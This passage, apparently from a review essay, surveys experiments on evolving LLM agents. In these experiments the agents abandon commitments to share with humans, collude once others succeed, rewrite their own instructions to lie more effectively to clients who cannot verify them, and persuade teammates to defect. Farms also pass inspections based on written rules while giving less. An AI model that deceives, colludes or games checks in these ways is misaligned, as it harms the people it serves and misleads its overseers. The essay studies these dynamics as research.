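Alignment declined in every treatment, though the averages over 100 rounds don't show this. Altruists stopped giving soonest. Simple enforcers declined more gradually, while norm enforcers stayed aligned longer and then declined more steeply. Over the last 20 rounds, alignment in these three groups averaged about 6%. Pragmatic enforcers stayed more aligned than the others throughout, but they also gave less and less.

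Farms rarely dropped humans from their constitutions all at once. Instead, they weakened their commitments to humans, added conditions to them, or replaced them with notes about seeds and growth. Many late constitutions still mentioned humans or had a partial sharing rule.

Agents' refusals to trade lasted longer than their generosity toward humans. At the end of the runs, when humans were getting very little, farms still turned down a significant share of trades. Chassang's theory of how enforcement unravels predicts the opposite order, in which agents first lose the rules that nobody checks and only later stop giving. In the experiment, humans kept losing beer to refused trades after the refusals had stopped protecting the humans' share.

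A weakness in the design may have contributed to this. Farms judged a partner by its written rules, not by how much beer it had given away. A farm that still promised 40% in its constitution could therefore have passed inspection while giving less.

The information farms used to revise their principles also favoured growth. Each farm's record of the round listed the beer it had invested and the new farms it had won, but not what humans gained from the beer they were given, so giving appeared only as a loss.

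### Selection or careless editing?

The farms' generosity could have declined because stingy farms won more land, or because the model kept dropping the rule when it edited the principles. Chassang's main experiment can't separate these explanations because it has no comparison in which farms die and multiply at random.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* compares markets with different payment rules. Its twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds, and mutated copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced bankrupt ones. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about these rules. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In one that charged for the length of the output, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that skipped their working paid less and were usually wrong.

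When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting alone may shift prompts in a consistent direction. If so, selection caused only part of the rise to 94%.

A rough calculation suggests that rewriting could have a large effect on the farms too. If the random rewrite is equally likely to hit any of ten slots, it overwrites the rule about giving in 2.5% of farms per round. With no selection and no other changes, about 8% of farms would still have the original rule after 100 rounds. If the rest gave nothing, average alignment over the whole run would be about 18%. The altruists' actual figure was 14%, so selection may have caused less of the loss of alignment than the evolutionary explanation implies. This is only a benchmark, because the general revision could have either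 weakened the rule further or restored parts of it.

### Which predictions survive?

The four constitutions finished in the order the theory suggests. The norm enforcers' late, steep fall also resembles the collapse that the replicator model predicts when mutation outpaces selection. We calculated earlier that the critical mutation rate is about 4.3% for farms that give half their output when 40% of farms are replaced per round. A norm enforcer has three rules about giving and trade, and the random rewrite changes one of them 7.5% of the time. Not every rewrite would make a farm selfish, but the general revision adds further changes, so the norm enforcers were probably near or above the critical rate.

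Chassang chose the high turnover and mutation rates to save money by speeding up evolution. The experiment therefore can't test the claim in his proof that norm enforcers resist a small invasion when changes are rare. It also can't test his result about long-run shares of time, which would require watching the dominant type change in both directions at very low mutation rates.

The success of the pragmatic constitution is also weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. In theory, pragmatic agents can recover from being a minority because they give nothing until they have a large majority. But Chassang's pragmatic farms had a rule to return 30% even after meeting a partner that shared nothing, so they would still grow more slowly than selfish farms when rare, and his proof doesn't cover them. He kept some giving because alignment in the earlier runs had drifted down gradually rather than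 dropping straight to zero.

The pragmatic farms may also have done best because their constitution mentioned returning beer to humans in three rules. The simple and norm enforcers' constitutions mentioned it in two, and the altruists' mentioned it once. Pragmatic farms also saw the average share returned to humans every round. A farm that lost one rule might therefore have kept giving because of the remaining rules, whether or not any partner enforced them.

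Chassang's repeat of the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, strengthens this suspicion. Alignment was 17%, 25%, 27% and 34%, in the same order as before, yet 84% to 86% of trades succeeded in all four groups. Altruists, who had no rule about refusing anyone, failed to trade about as often as enforcers did. Enforcers may have refused the right partners more often, which the overall success rate doesn't measure. Giving altruists the same number of reminders without any trade rules would be a simple test.

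The repeats show that the pragmatic constitution's lead doesn't depend on one model, because it also came first in two single runs with gpt-5-mini. Those runs used different ways of choosing the principle to rewrite. The order of the other enforcers is less certain. Norm enforcers beat simple enforcers 30% to 22% in one run and lost 26% to 28% in the other.

### Do the agents respond to payoffs at all?

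Proposals to deter misaligned agents often assume an agent will notice when the payoffs change. Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested this assumption in 3,950 games with five current models (*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, 2026).

Each game had six players, who started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units towards a joint target of 120. If the group missed the target, everyone lost their remaining units with a known probability. The group does best by reaching the target exactly, at 20 units per player, when that probability is above 50%, and by contributing nothing when it is below 50%.

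Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero, though doing so could only lose them money. Luna contributed nothing at zero risk but its usual share at a risk of 10%. Strong risk aversion could explain the contributions at low risk, but not those at zero risk.

Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered had some effect. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 then contributed 0.3 units on average and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 1.4, but both still contributed about 20 at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at 10% risk (7.7 units) and the fair share at 90%.

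The models could often work out the right answer but didn't act on it. When asked separately, three of them mostly identified which plan had the higher expected payoff, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same. In 1,000 games against scripted partners, a model played the best possible response 186 times, and each time that response was the fair share.

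These results make the evolutionary models more plausible in one respect, because an agent that follows a habit whatever the stakes is close to the fixed "type" they assume. The results are less encouraging for deterrence, because a larger penalty may not change what such an agent does. The penalty would then have to work by getting people to stop copying the agent.

Huynh and colleagues also applied a selection process to the models' payoffs. In a population of six, where all the agents play in the same game, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. In a population of 30 with moderate or high risk, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share. The switch came at only seven or eight agents. In a small population, an agent can get ahead by lowering its own payoff if this lowers its rivals' payoffs more,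 but the advantage fades quickly as the population grows.

### When agents see what worked for others

Agents may still react to one another even if they barely react to a stated risk. In the games with scripted partners who gave fixed amounts, the partners' behaviour accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in four of the models' contributions, while the level of risk accounted for very little.

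*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied how a forbidden behaviour spreads by imitation. Eight agents running on Qwen3-8B decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20%, while agents that stayed out kept their capital. All the agents saw every choice and result before the next round. The researchers also trained two versions of the model to avoid collusion, one with pairs of preferred and rejected answers (DPO) and the other with reinforcement learning (GRPO).

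When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 77% of the untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57% after DPO and 36% after GRPO. Collusion then rose over the rounds when the threshold was two or four agents. When it was six or eight, early failures discouraged agents, and collusion often fell almost to zero. In one group trained with GRPO, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The agents that joined later cited the others' success.

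Colluding is worthwhile on average if an agent has at least an even chance of finding three partners. If each of the other seven agents colludes with a probability of 36%, that chance is about 48%. GRPO had brought the population almost exactly to its tipping point, so a few early successes at colluding could undo the training. A little more training might have produced the opposite result, though three rounds in seven invented scenarios are too little evidence to be sure. The experiment demonstrates a tipping point in imitation rather than an invasion by copying, because no agent reproduced and joining a successful majority was in each agent's interest.

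An agent's own experience can have a similar effect. In another test, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to encourage a model to use a coding tool on maths problems, then gave it a series of easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. After five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems had dropped from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy from 59% to 45%.

Written instructions can drift the same way when an agent revises them to win. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models competed for contracts by describing their abilities to a client that couldn't verify their claims. After a session, each model reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. With deception allowed, one revision raised Qwen3-Max's success rate from 12% to 56%, and the model made false claims more often.

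The revision mostly made the lying more effective. Every model was already making at least one false claim in 84% or more of its single-turn bids before the revision, without permission to deceive. A single revision with no population of competing types can't establish the paper's claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. The experiment does show how quickly agents revising their own principles can find a profitable fault when the client has no way to detect it.

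### A few defectors among cooperators

Several experiments place a defector into a cooperative group. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Seyedin, Yun and colleagues gave each of five agents 20 tokens per round. Every token an agent put into a common pool grew to 1.6, which the group shared equally, so the contributor got back only 0.32. When all five agents ran the same model and could not communicate, Alibaba's Qwen Plus never contributed, xAI's Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always contributed.

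In a group of one Qwen agent and four Claude agents, cooperation stayed at 99.5% over 20 rounds, though any contribution above zero counted as cooperation. Mixed groups of five different models did worse. In every such group that included Qwen, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower than when the same group had an elected manager who could fine and reward members. In the one mixed group without Qwen, cooperation barely differed between the two setups.

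Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can contain one defector but not two. Their results don't fully fit this rule, because the mix with Qwen but without Grok also declined. Each agent accounts for 20 points of a five-member group's rate, so even the largest decline is no bigger than if one agent had stopped contributing. This suggests that the cooperators mostly kept contributing while others exploited them. With a manager, all the mixes reached 99% or 100%. But each set-up had at most five trials, and the agents didn't copy higher earners. Before fines and rewards, an agent that contributes nothing always earns more than the rest of its group, so copying could have produced a less reassuring result.

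A lone defector does more damage when the rest of the group pays no more than the target requires. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target in the collective-risk game. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, which usually skipped its last payment, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which paid slightly more than necessary, did much better with the same partner.

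In the revised version of Willis and colleagues' study of hundreds of agents, payoffs collapsed for every model tested as the selfish share of a group grew. How fast they collapsed depended on both the model and the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite held up best in the public goods game, but its strategies for sharing a common resource failed badly in large groups.

A defector can also persuade the others to defect. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), Hsing, Zheng and colleagues had teams of five agents discuss whether to cooperate with another team and then vote, so no single agent could decide the outcome. They trained one agent to argue for defection and placed it among unmodified copies of LLaMA-3.1-8B. Cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

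Persuasion could also increase cooperation. One agent trained to argue for cooperation raised the cooperation rate in teams of Qwen3-14B from 25% to 62%, but only to 38% when it could announce its vote but not give reasons. When the researchers removed a single persuader from teams that had settled on cooperation, the rate dropped from 93% to 64%, still far above the starting rate of untrained teams. However, the remaining agents could see the previous round's result, so they may have kept cooperating because it had worked rather than because they had been persuaded.

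Persuaders had much less influence when agents spoke only in pairs. In a trading simulation with 100 agents, Hsing and colleagues found that trades between two untrained agents succeeded about 30% to 35% of the time until trained cooperators made up half the population, and even then the rate was only 38%. Even a few defectors can therefore be dangerous if they can address the whole group, and they can spread their behaviour without earning more than other agents. Refusing to trade with them would not prevent this if other agents still read their messages.
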